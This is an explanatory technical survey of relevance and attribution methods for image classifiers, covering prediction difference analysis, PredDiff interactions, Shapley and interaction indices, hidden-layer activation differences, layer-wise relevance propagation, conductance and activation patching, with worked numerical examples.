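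Fumagalli and colleagues call the effect of a feature by itself its pure effect, and the effect of removing it from the complete input its full effect. In their example with four strongly correlated features, all four had equally high pure effects under conditional sampling, including the one the model didn't use, because any one of them predicts the other three. A contextual map with a good fill-in model could therefore highlight patches that the classifier ignores.

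For photographs, Gu and Tresp cut out a square of about 20 by 20 pixels, enlarge it to the classifier's input size of 224 by 224, and classify the result, instead of using a fill-in model. To limit blurring, they cut the square from the original photograph rather than the shrunken copy. The enlargement assumes that the classifier responds to an object the same way at any position or size. A few zebra stripes enlarged eleven times become a few broad bars, and the network's output for those bars may not resemble its output for a zebra seen through a small hole. Gu and Tresp acknowledge that the method works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and position, and that it is unsuitable for centred handwritten digits. They also note that very small patches make f(x_i) meaningless.

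Their maps do look better on some pictures. In a picture of a tiger, PDA marked the grass as relevant and contextual PDA marked the tiger. They also covered the highest-scoring point of each map with a 9 by 9 square in 1,000 photographs. Covering the points chosen by contextual PDA lowered VGG16's log-odds more than covering those chosen by PDA or LIME. This success is slightly odd, because it shows that removing one small patch does change the output measurably.

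An explanation for VGG16 took 43 seconds instead of 87 minutes, about 120 times faster. Much of the speedup comes from moving the window five pixels at a time and classifying each position once, which ordinary PDA could also do.

### Main effects and joint effects

*PredDiff* keeps the rest of the picture and removes two patches, separately and together. Call their actual contents y and z, and the rest of the picture **x**. Capital letters stand for new contents from the fill-in model. Blücher and colleagues split the output for a picture with both patches replaced into four parts:

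$$f(\mathbf{x}, Y, Z) = f(\mathbf{x}, y, z) + f^Y + f^Z + f^{YZ}$$

$$f^Y = f(\mathbf{x}, Y, z) - f(\mathbf{x}, y, z), \qquad f^Z = f(\mathbf{x}, y, Z) - f(\mathbf{x}, y, z)$$

$$f^{YZ} = f(\mathbf{x}, Y, Z) - f(\mathbf{x}, Y, z) - f(\mathbf{x}, y, Z) + f(\mathbf{x}, y, z)$$

The first part is the original output. The next two are the changes from replacing one patch, and the last is whatever those changes leave unexplained. Averaging over the fillings, and reversing the signs so that a loss counts as positive relevance, gives

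$$\text{relevance of the pair} = \text{main effect of } y + \text{main effect of } z + \text{joint effect}$$

The joint effect of patches y and z is the loss from removing both minus the sum of the losses from removing each alone. It is zero when the output is the sum of one part that doesn't depend on y and another that doesn't depend on z.

Blücher and colleagues work through the logical OR of two features, which is the maximum of their values. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both are 1, replacing either one leaves the output at 1, so both main effects are zero. Replacing both lowers the average output to 3/4, and this loss of 1/4 is entirely a joint effect.

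| Function | Inputs | Main effect, x₁ | Main effect, x₂ | Joint effect | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| OR | (1, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| OR | (0, 0) | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 |
| AND | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 3/4 |

In 2010, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko used the OR function to argue against this family of methods, because neither input seemed relevant. Blücher and colleagues answer that the relevance is in the joint effect. That's fair if the joint effect is read together with the main effects. The joint effect is 1/4 both for (1, 1), where either input is enough, and for (0, 0), where there is no evidence for the class, so only the main effects distinguish the two cases.

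The bigger limitation is that pairwise effects can miss evidence repeated in more than two patches. If three patches are each sufficient, removing any two of them changes nothing, so every main effect and every pairwise joint effect is zero. The decomposition extends to groups of three or more patches, but covering every group among N patches takes 2^N terms. Treating a whole zebra as one patch, which *PredDiff* allows, requires less computation, but then somebody has to guess in advance which regions belong together.

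The number of combinations is large even for pairs. Fifty superpixels form 1,225 pairs, and the 46,225 positions of a 10 by 10 window form more than a billion. To avoid measuring every pair, Blücher and colleagues pick one superpixel, usually the one with the highest relevance, and measure its joint effect with each of the others.

They measured joint effects on the same handwritten digits they had used to compare fill-in models, with 600 fillings and a simple network with 97.8 percent accuracy. The joint effects were concentrated in a few places. For a 5, the most relevant superpixel was a characteristic piece of empty space, and it interacted strongly with the corner that encloses it. For a 4, the empty space in the middle interacted with a vertical stroke. These interactions make sense because empty space helps identify a digit only in combination with the lines around it.

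The experiment on natural images used the five bird photographs, a VGG16 network and 100 fillings, each a single colour drawn from the same picture. The largest joint effects occurred among the superpixels that were most relevant individually, while randomly chosen superpixels had almost no joint effects. Some strong effects linked distant regions, which enlarging a square window would not have revealed.

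This result suggests that searching only among the highest scores could save computation, but it can't show that doing so is safe. Two fully redundant patches both have individual scores of zero, so a search that starts from the highest score will never start from either of them.

### Logarithms and calibration

Blücher and colleagues chose log-probability so that patches which don't interact would have no joint effect. For two patches that are independent given the class and the rest of the picture, and a fill-in model that treats them as independent, Bayes's theorem gives

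$$p(c \mid \mathbf{x}, y, z) = p(c \mid \mathbf{x}) \cdot \frac{p(y \mid c, \mathbf{x})}{p(y \mid \mathbf{x})} \cdot \frac{p(z \mid c, \mathbf{x})}{p(z \mid \mathbf{x})}$$

Each patch multiplies the probability of the class by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the joint effect is zero.

Suppose the rest of the picture gives the class a probability of 0.1, one patch doubles it and the other triples it, so the whole picture gives 0.6. In log-probability, the patches have main effects of 1 and 1.585 bits, and removing both lowers the score by 2.585 bits, exactly their sum. Plain probabilities and log-odds would both show an interaction where there is none. With plain probabilities, the main effects are 0.3 and 0.4, but removing both patches lowers the probability by only 0.5, which leaves a joint effect of −0.2. With log-odds, the joint effect is −0.64 bits.

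Blücher and colleagues meet the condition on the fill-in model by drawing two fillings for the pair of patches and combining the first patch of one with the second patch of the other. The resulting pictures are slightly less realistic because the two patches come from different fillings. They consider this a minor problem compared with the fill-in model's own errors.

Log-probability barely changes when a classifier is nearly certain, so removing the zebra's head changes VGG16's log-probability by only 0.0006 bits. Gu and Tresp changed the method to handle this saturation. Blücher and colleagues instead rely on calibration, which they regard as the natural way to handle it without changing the method. For example, if a two-class classifier's probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.9995, calibration that divides its class scores by three turns this into a fall from 0.956 to 0.926, or 0.045 bits.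 This helps when the network is overconfident.

But calibration only corrects for the compression by softmax. If removing a patch doesn't change the class scores, dividing them all by three before and after the removal won't create a difference. *PredDiff* needs its joint effects to handle evidence that is truly redundant.

### Averaging over every combination of patches

Shapley values avoid the choice between hiding one patch and hiding all the others by averaging over every possible set of visible patches. Let v(S) be the output when only the patches in S are visible. With n patches in total, the Shapley value of patch i is

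$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(B_{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(B_{\pi}) \right]$$

The sum runs over all n! orders π in which the patches could be revealed, and B_π is the set of patches that come before i in the order π. The values always add up to the difference between the model's output for the full image and its output with every patch hidden.

For max(1, 1, 0), with hidden features counted as 0, whichever of x₁ and x₂ is revealed first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each is revealed before the other in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The Shapley value of x₃ is also 0 when the classifier needs both x₁ and x₂, unlike its contextual PDA score.

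The table compares the measures for two features that are both 1, again with hidden features counted as 0. The interaction is the output with both features visible, minus the two outputs with only one visible, plus the output with neither.

| Function | Each feature alone | Each feature removed | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
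| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two patches get Shapley values of 0.5 each whether the classifier computes their OR or their AND. The values therefore don't show whether either patch would have been enough or the classifier needed both, although removing one patch leaves the output unchanged under OR and drops it from 1 to 0 under AND. The values match because OR and AND differ only by a function that equals 1 when exactly one patch is visible. Swapping the visible patches for the hidden ones leaves that function unchanged, and every function with this symmetry has Shapley values of zero. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property to estimate the values with less computation.

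The exact calculation needs the classifier's output for all 2^n subsets of n patches. Sixteen patches require 65,536 runs of the classifier. Fifty superpixels require about 10^15, which would take 36,000 years at a thousand runs per second. Image applications depend on sampling or other approximations, according to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026). These can be checked against exact values only when the patches are very coarse. That paper's estimator was tested on a vision transformer with the picture cut into a four by four grid, which gives squares of 56 by 56 pixels on a 224 by 224 picture. The image tests in *ShapleyOG* (2026), a newer estimator, have 14 or 16 regions.

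Sampling Shapley values also hides far more of the image at once than PDA does. A typical subset leaves out half of the patches, whereas *PredDiff* hides one or two at a time. Blücher and colleagues show that fillings look increasingly unnatural as they cover more of the image. In their test on 50 digits, *PredDiff* maps stabilised within 50 runs of the classifier per superpixel, while sampled Shapley values were still noisy after 600. They compared each method with its own result after 1,200 runs, so the test measures how quickly a map stabilises, not whether it is correct.

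### Using only the neighbourhood

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) reduces the number of subsets by assuming that a feature interacts mainly with nearby features. Hierarchical methods such as that of Rashid and colleagues also save runs by splitting regions step by step.

L-Shapley applies the Shapley formula to a small neighbourhood. For pixel i, the neighbourhood contains all pixels within k horizontal or vertical steps. Everything outside stays hidden. With k = 1 the neighbourhood has five pixels, and the whole map takes about 16 runs per pixel. With k = 2 it has 13 pixels, which form 8,192 subsets.

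C-Shapley goes further and keeps only connected sets within the neighbourhood:

$$\tilde{\phi}_i = \sum_{U} \frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|} \left[ v(U) - v(U \setminus \{i\}) \right]$$

The sum runs over all connected sets U that contain i. The weight is the chance that, in a random order, i comes after the rest of U but before the two features that border U. This weight suits features in a row, such as the words of a sentence. A region in a picture has more neighbours, so its exact weight would be smaller.

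Chen and colleagues also bound the error. Suppose that, given any part of its neighbourhood, a feature shares at most ε of information with everything farther away, whether or not the class is known. Then the average error is at most 4ε for L-Shapley and, under a similar extra condition on the connected sets, at most 6ε for C-Shapley. The condition on neighbourhoods is close to the assumption behind the Gaussian fill-in model, that a pixel depends mostly on its surroundings.

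They tested C-Shapley on individual pixels of small pictures, which were handwritten 3s and 8s and 32-pixel-wide photographs of deer and horses. They used four runs of the network per pixel and fitted a weighted regression to the outputs for all squares of up to 4 by 4 pixels. Masking the pixels that C-Shapley ranked highest lowered the log-odds more than masking those chosen by two general Shapley approximations or a gradient map. When the network mistook a 3 for an 8, or an 8 for a 3, the top-ranked pixels were the ones that could form the wrong digit. They left out L-Shapley because it would have needed nearly 16,000 runs per picture.

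Neither method suits the two zebras well. L-Shapley scores each zebra while the other is completely hidden, so both get full credit and the scores no longer add up to the output. That may be acceptable, but if the classifier needs two distant parts, such as both wheels of a bicycle, each part scores zero because the other is always hidden. And when only a few neighbouring pixels of the picture remain, most of the input is filling.

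### Redundant pixels and redundant evidence

So far the redundancy has been in the classifier, which needs only one of two features even if they are unrelated in the data. Neighbouring pixels are redundant in the data, because they predict each other even if the classifier uses both.

In the earlier example, where the function adds two nearly equal pixels, *PredDiff*'s single-pixel scores are only 0.05 each, while the conditional Shapley values are 1 each. Sharing the credit between the pixels, as Shapley values do, seems more useful here, because a map that is blank where the evidence is strongest will mislead most readers.

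The joint effect doesn't recover the missing amount in an obvious way. Its main effects come from filling each patch from **x** alone, without using the other patch of the pair. In the two-pixel example, there are no other pixels to fill from, so the main effects are 1 and 1 and the joint effect is zero. Zero is correct because the function only adds the pixels. But someone who compares the original single scores of 0.05 with the pair's score of 2 could easily mistake the gap for an interaction inside the classifier.

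Sharing credit between correlated features can also obscure their individual effects. Blücher and colleagues tested Shapley values and *PredDiff* on a known function of four features, with the correlation between features set to 0.7. The function included a sine curve in one feature and an interaction between two others. In the Shapley values, the plots for individual features tilted because each included part of the other features' effects, and the interaction was no longer recognisable. *PredDiff* preserved the sine curve and the interaction, although its scores were smaller.

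### Newer measures of interaction

Several recent methods look for groups of patches directly, but there is no single correct way to score a group. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the axioms that single out the Shapley value for individual features allow many different scores for pairs. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both average the interaction over sets of other visible patches, with different weights. If four patches are each sufficient on its own, the Shapley index for any two of them is −1/3 and the Banzhaf index is −1/4. *PredDiff*'s joint effect, which keeps the other two visible, is 0. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) builds on the Banzhaf index.

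Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, avoid computing any index in full. Their method, MoXI, starts with a fully masked picture and repeatedly reveals the patch that raises the classifier's output most, given what is already visible. The gain from patch b is its effect alone plus its interaction with the visible set S:

$$v(S \cup \{b\}) - v(S) = \left[ v(\{b\}) - v(\emptyset) \right] + I(S, b)$$

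They illustrate this with a function that adds up the distinct numbers in a collection, so that {2, 2, 1} gives 3. The second 2 is worth 2 on its own, but its interaction with the first is −2, so it adds nothing. If the numbers were patches, a list of those with the highest individual scores would include both 2s.

On ImageNet photographs, a vision transformer reached 90 percent accuracy with 4 percent of the patches visible when MoXI chose them, but needed 25 percent of the patches when Shapley values were used to choose them. In a photograph of a duck, MoXI revealed some of the sea as well as the bird. Ranking all 196 patches of a picture takes at most 19,306 runs of the model. The test favours MoXI, because the method maximises almost exactly what the test measures. Also, a few patches that are enough by themselves may not be the ones that decide the classification of the full picture.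 A second version of MoXI removes patches from the complete picture instead. In the example with the maximum, its first choice would be arbitrary, since no single removal changes anything.

*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) extends the approach to programs that locate objects. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) instead selects regions with high Shapley values while penalising overlap between them. It used 50,000 samples, which would take about two days to collect at about 1,000 an hour.

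*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) finds interacting pixels by using second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one pixel changes with the value of another. The method starts from a pixel that a gradient-based method ranks highly and collects up to 2,000 pixel features, preferably from the same segment of the picture, whose second derivative with the starting pixel exceeds a threshold. It builds five sets this way. On four networks and two datasets, removing the regions that H-Sets ranked highest reduced accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by MoXI or four other methods. With VGG16 on ImageNet, the scores were 0.34 for H-Sets and 0.32 for MoXI.

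It isn't clear how much of this comes from the interactions. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 hardly changed the score for MobileNet on ImageNet, and the results on bird photographs were similar. Starting from random pixels lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.50 for VGG16 on bird photographs. The threshold also admits only positive second derivatives. Redundant evidence has negative ones, as the interaction of −1 for OR suggests, so the method as defined would miss it. Mehrotra and colleagues use second derivatives only to find the sets, not to score them, because saturation makes these derivatives vanish, but the search can still miss a set where the model's output is flat.

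A negative interaction doesn't prove redundancy either. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) measures Shapley interactions between 49 image patches and the words of a question, and by its definition a negative value can mean either conflict or redundancy. In one example, the model correctly answered no when asked whether both dogs in a picture were white. The patches of the brown dog interacted positively with the question and those of the white dog negatively. Wang and Wang take this as a sign that the model filtered out misleading evidence, but the negative values could also mean redundancy.

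*Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) addresses this ambiguity with a separate score for redundancy. Two features count as redundant if either is nearly enough on its own and showing both adds little to the stronger one without contradicting it. Suppose one pair of patches gives an output of 1 whether the patches are shown separately or together, while another pair gives 0.5 for each patch alone and 0 for both together. The interaction is −1 in both cases, but only the first pair is redundant. Telling the pairs apart takes no extra runs of the classifier, because the interaction already uses the outputs for each patch alone and for both together.

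## Measuring influence through hidden layers

A network computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers between the pixels and the class scores. Each number is the activation of one hidden unit for a given picture. A relevance map for the output may show that removing a cat's ear lowers the score for "tabby cat", but it doesn't show how the removal changed these activations.

One can measure how much a patch of the image affects a hidden unit, how much that unit affects a unit in a later layer, or how much of the patch's effect on the output passes through the hidden unit. A large value for one of these doesn't imply a large value for another. Prediction difference analysis has formulas for the first two but not for the third.

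### The activation difference

Zintgraf and colleagues apply the averaging formula to hidden layers. Let **h** be the activations of one layer and z a unit in a later layer, whose value depends on **h**. If unit h_i is unknown, the expected value of z is

$$g(z \mid \mathbf{h}_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{h_i} p(h_i \mid \mathbf{h}_{\setminus i})\; z(\mathbf{h}_{\setminus i}, h_i)$$

and the activation difference is the actual value minus this average:

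$$\mathrm{AD}_i(z \mid \mathbf{h}) = z(\mathbf{h}) - g(z \mid \mathbf{h}_{\setminus i})$$

If **h** stands for the pixels and z for a class probability, the first formula is the one for p(c|**x**\i). If z is a hidden unit instead, the activation difference measures how much a pixel or patch influences that unit.

Suppose z = 2h₁ − h₂ and **h** = (3, 1), so z is 5. If h₁ averages 1 when h₂ = 1, then z averages 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 with h₁ unknown, and the activation difference is 4. This is the weight of h₁ times the gap between its actual and expected values, as with the linear functions of pixels.

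The shortcut of Zhou and Kainz, which averages a unit's inputs instead of its outputs, can give the wrong activation difference for units that replace negative totals with zero. Let z = max(0, h₁ − 2), and let h₁ be −1 or 3 with equal probability. If h₁ is actually 3, z is 1. The average of z is 0.5, so the activation difference is 0.5. The shortcut would use the average h₁, which is 1, and get z = 0 and a difference of 1.

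Activation differences also have no fixed scale. In a network of such units, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation differences but leaves every prediction unchanged. We can therefore compare the effects of two patches on the same unit, but not the effects of one patch on different units.

### Feature maps in GoogLeNet

A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions in the picture. The units that share a filter form a grid called a feature map. Zintgraf and colleagues took a photograph of a tabby cat, computed the relevance of the picture for every unit in a feature map, and averaged the results over the map. They did this for three layers of GoogLeNet, using conditional sampling and the usual patches of 10 by 10 pixels.

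In the first convolutional layer, the averages show where the picture excites or suppresses simple filters such as edge detectors. In what the paper calls a middle layer, some maps respond to higher-level features like the cat's face. Only a few maps respond in the last convolutional layer, which the paper interprets as a sign that the units are highly specialised. The paper also follows several maps from the middle layer across different pictures. One responds mostly to the eyes of animals, and another mostly to the background.

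That layer is the output of the first of GoogLeNet's nine inception blocks, so it is fairly early in the network. Going by the sizes of the filters before it, each of its units depends on a square of at most 59 by 59 pixels in the 224 by 224 image. A square that size can contain an eye, but it is too small to show whether it is part of a scene's background. The "background" map probably responds to textures that backgrounds tend to have, such as grass or blur. The "eye" map might likewise respond to any dark disc with a light rim, and a handful of photographs isn't enough to determine whether it does.

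Averaging the activation differences over a feature map gives the same result as taking the difference in the map's average activation, so the software can average the units first and store one number per map. This needs no extra runs, since every run of the classifier already computes all the hidden activations. But if a patch raises one unit's activation and lowers another's by the same amount, the two changes cancel and add nothing to the score, even though both units respond to the patch.

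All these experiments removed patches of the image, so they show which patches affect a hidden unit but not how that unit affects later units. In 2016, Zintgraf and colleagues had introduced the formula for treating a hidden unit as unknown, but neither version of the paper has a figure showing results from it.

### Why a hidden unit is hard to treat as unknown

The formula requires the probability of one activation given all the others in its layer. The pixels around a removed patch usually don't fully determine its contents, but the other activations in a layer may fully determine the missing one, because they are all computed from the same image.

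GoogLeNet's first layer turns the 150,528 numbers of an image into 64 feature maps of 112 by 112 units, or 802,816 activations. Because there are more than five activations for every input number, any single activation can almost certainly be calculated from the rest, at least before the step that sets negative values to zero. A perfect fill-in model would therefore restore the original value of any activation that was removed. The activation difference would then be zero for every unit in the layer, even though the later layers get all their input from this layer.

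This is an extreme form of the redundant-pixel problem. A cruder fill-in model would give nonzero scores, but they would depend as much on the model's imprecision as on what the unit does. Removing a whole block of neighbouring units across all 64 maps makes more sense, for the same reason that removing patches makes more sense than removing single pixels.

The alternative is to overwrite the unit without regard to the others, as in marginal sampling. The argument of Janzing and colleagues for intervening seems strongest here, since the later layers receive only numbers, which the experimenter can set. However, there may be no picture that could produce the resulting combination of values, so the objection about unrealistic inputs applies too.

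In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) run a vision transformer on a photograph and on a copy in which an inpainting model has replaced the object. They take their replacement activations from the copy, which avoids modelling hidden units altogether. These activations occur together in a plausible picture, but replacing only some of them still leaves the network with a mixture of activations from two pictures.

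### Class score or probability

Choosing between a class score and a softmax probability also means choosing a layer, because z can be a unit just before softmax or just after it. Zintgraf and colleagues compared the two with AlexNet on a photograph whose top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three maps for the class scores looked much alike, since the same features identify any elephant. The maps for the probabilities differed, and the ears were the deciding feature.

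To illustrate the pattern with invented numbers, suppose the scores for elephant classes A, B and C are 8, 7 and 6, and no other class matters. The trunk contributes 3 to each score, and the ears contribute 2 to A's score only.

| Removed part | Change measured | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk | Activation difference of the class score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trunk | Weight of evidence (bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
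| Ears | Activation difference of the class score | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ears | Weight of evidence (bits) | 2.9 | −2.1 | −1.4 |

The trunk is the strongest feature in all three score maps but is absent from the probability maps, because removing it does not change how the elephant classes score relative to one another. The probability maps show why the classifier chose this elephant class over the others, while the score maps are more useful for finding which features led it to recognise an elephant at all.

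Adding the same number to all 1,000 class scores doesn't change any probability, so ordinary training does little to fix their common level. A patch that raises every score by 3 looks like strong evidence in every score map, even though it doesn't favour any class. Mapping the difference between two class scores removes this effect.

### Why two differences do not multiply

Suppose removing a patch lowers a hidden unit by 1, and treating the unit as unknown lowers the output by 2. The drop of 2 corresponds to the whole gap between the unit's actual and expected values. If that gap is 4 and the output is linear in the unit, lowering the unit by 1 lowers the output by 0.5, so the patch contributes 0.5 to the output through this unit. Multiplying the two original changes would wrongly give a contribution of 2.

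Dividing by the gap between a hidden value h and its expected value doesn't help once the later layers are nonlinear. Suppose the output is max(0, h − 3), h is 4, and its expected value is 0. Treating h as unknown lowers the output from 1 to 0, and dividing by the gap of 4 gives a loss of 0.25 per unit of h. If removing the patch lowers h from 4 to 3, the predicted loss is therefore 0.25, but the output actually falls from 1 to 0.

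A patch also affects many units at once. Suppose it raises h₁ and h₂ from 0 to 1 and the output is max(h₁, h₂). Resetting either unit alone changes nothing, while resetting both lowers the output by 1. The share of the effect that passes through h₁ is 0 if h₂ keeps its value, 0.5 if the effect is split equally between the two units, and 1 if h₂ has already been reset. Any method that returns a single number therefore needs a rule for how to treat h₂. Shares from different layers also can't be added up, because an effect that passes through a unit in layer 3 and another in layer 4 would be counted twice.

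### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and divide it among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until they reach the pixels. Their conservation rule requires every layer to add up to the same total:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

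Here R is relevance, l numbers the layers, and layer 1 holds the pixels. In the basic version, unit k passes its relevance back to the units that feed it in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_j a_j w_{jk}}$$

where a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik the weight of its connection to k. The relevance of unit i is the sum of all the amounts it receives. This does trace routes. To find the part of each pixel's relevance that came through one hidden unit, one keeps that unit's relevance, sets the rest of its layer to zero and carries on backwards.

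In the example z = 2h₁ − h₂ at (3, 1), the contributions are 6 and −1. If z has a relevance of 5, h₁ gets a relevance of 6 and h₂ gets −1. The activation difference for h₁ was 4 because it used the expected value of h₁, which is 1, as the baseline, whereas this rule in effect uses zero.

The basic formula becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 6 and −5.9 turn a relevance of 1 into 60 and −59. One remedy, the αβ rule, divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives the general form, which multiplies the positive part by α and the negative part by β, with α − β = 1. The table shows the rule applied to z = 2h₁ − h₂ with a relevance of 5.

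| Rule | h₁ | h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 10 | −5 | 5 |

All three rules conserve relevance, but they differ on whether h₂ counts against z. Bach and colleagues warn that conservation alone does not determine a unique map, and that a map satisfying it may not be meaningful. They give an example of a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the output. In practice, the total is often only approximately conserved, because the constant terms in each layer and the small numbers added for stability absorb some of the relevance.

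The choice of rule can also decide whether the map depends on the class. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) tested several rules on image classifiers and found that all but one ranked the pixels almost the same way for the predicted class and the second-ranked class. With these rules, the class affects only the first step back from the output. Rules that give such similar rankings can't pick out, for example, the ears that distinguish two kinds of elephant. The exception was the basic formula, which in those networks amounts to multiplying each pixel by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel.

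Vision transformers use two operations that, according to *Playing the Network Backward*, break conservation. One rescales each token's values by their own mean and spread, and the other computes from the picture how strongly each token draws on the others. A common solution is to record the spread and the attention strengths during the normal run and treat them as constants in the backward pass. The explanation then covers the information the tokens passed on, but leaves out a patch's role in directing attention to another patch. *HiLRP* (2026) adds a rule for transformers that merge tokens as they go, and a safeguard against rescaling steps that would otherwise wipe out the relevance of deep layers without warning.

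### Neuron conductance

Multiplying effects along a route does work if the steps are small enough. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, build on integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives while a baseline picture, such as a black one, changes gradually into the real one. They define the conductance of a hidden unit y for pixel i as

$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^y(\mathbf{x}) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'))}{\partial y} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

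where **x**′ is the baseline, F is the output and α runs from 0 to 1 as the picture appears. The first derivative is the output's response to a tiny change in the unit, and the second is the unit's response to a tiny change in the pixel. Over a tiny step everything is close to linear, so their product is the effect along that route.

For example, let h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁, and let the output be min(h₁, 1) + h₂. Both pixels are 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. As the pixels increase together from 0 to 1, h₁ rises from 0 to 2, but it affects the output only until it reaches 1, halfway through.

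| Pixel | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The total of 2 equals the difference between the outputs for the picture and the baseline, as it would for any single hidden layer that all the routes cross. Resetting x₂ to 0 would not change the output, because x₁ alone brings h₁ up to 1. Conductance still gives x₂ half the credit for h₁, so it handles this kind of saturation.

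The drawback is that the result depends on the network's responses to images along the path from the baseline to the photograph. These include half-black versions of the photograph, which may not have appeared in the training data. Changing the baseline can also change how the credit is divided.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on a GoogLeNet with 5,484 filters, treating all the units of a filter as one. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance and switched each off in turn. The filters' conductance correlated at 0.79 with the resulting fall in the class score. Changing the predicted class required switching off 3.7 filters on average and 16 at most. A simpler measure, the activation times the derivative, had a higher correlation of 0.92. They discount this result because switching off one filter at a time closely resembles what the simpler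 measure computes. That is a fair objection, but it also means the test can't show that conductance is the better measure.

Their other test supports it more clearly. They trained simple classifiers to tell five classes apart using only the highest-ranked filters. With five filters, accuracy over four sets of classes was 69 percent for conductance and 57 percent for activation times derivative. With twenty, it was 88 and 84 percent. Both tests treat a filter as a whole, so neither checks how conductance divides one pixel's effect among the filters, which is the part specific to that method.

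### Replacing hidden activations

A more direct method, called activation patching, overwrites some activations during a run and lets the remaining layers continue. "Patching" here does not refer to patches of pixels. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes patching whole layers, attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) and single neurons. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), each measurement takes another full run of the network, which requires a lot of compute for a model with many components.

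Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use it to measure how much of the effect of one part of a picture still passes through its original location. They run the classifier on a picture with a visual cue, such as the water behind a bird, and on a matched picture without it. At layer l, they overwrite the activations at the cue's location with those from the picture without the cue. The share of the cue's effect that this undoes is

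$$W_l = \frac{S_c(\mathbf{x}) - S_c^{(l)}}{S_c(\mathbf{x}) - S_c(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus q})}$$

where S_c(**x**) is the class score with the cue, S_c(**x**\q) the score without it, and S_c^(l) the score after overwriting at layer l. If the score is 10 with the cue, 6 without it and 7 after overwriting, W is 0.75, so three quarters of the effect still passed through that location.

In a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on two sets of pictures, W fell to a low value and stayed there in 86 to 93 percent of cases. It reached this low value at a median depth of 57 to 66 percent of the way through the network, and by then the cue's influence had moved to other locations. Some fall is unavoidable in a transformer that classifies from a separate class token, because overwriting the image tokens after the last layer can't affect the output. The depth at which W falls is therefore more informative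 than the fall itself. Past roughly the middle of these networks, a unit's position is a poor guide to which part of the picture it depends on.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a small-scale example of the same effect in a transformer trained to count objects. Copying one object's middle-layer activation from a picture with two objects into the model's run on a picture with one object changed the predicted count from 1 to 2, so that activation carried information about the whole picture.

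*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) scores a patch by inserting its hidden activations, and those of its immediate neighbours, into the model's run on a blank picture and recording the class score. This is similar to classifying a single patch, as Gu and Tresp did, but has the advantage that the model has already interpreted the patch in context. The drawback is that a patch of sky beside a bird may score well because of information it picked up from the bird. To limit this, Izadi and colleagues overwrite activations only in the first two thirds of the layers, since attention to other objects and the background grows in later layers. According to Wang and Lu's measurements, some influence has already begun to spread by then.

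Żukowska and colleagues test connections instead of units. They go through the connections between a transformer's components one at a time, replacing what each transmits with the value from the inpainted picture. If the class score hardly changes relative to the others, they remove the connection permanently before testing the next. The remaining connections form a circuit, which should classify about as well as the full network. Their circuits needed up to ten times fewer connections than those of earlier methods. When two connections carry the same evidence, the one tested first will probably be removed and the other kept, so the network may still use a connection that is missing from the circuit.

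### How the replacement value changes the result

Overwriting an activation, like filling in a patch, requires choosing a replacement value. The usual choices are zero, the activation's average over many pictures, and its value in another picture. The table shows each choice applied to h₁ in z = 2h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, assuming that h₁ averages 2 and is 5 in the other picture.

| Replacement for h₁ | Value | Fall in z |
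|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Average over many pictures | 2 | 2 |
| Value from another picture | 5 | −4 |
| Expected value given h₂ | 1 | 4 |

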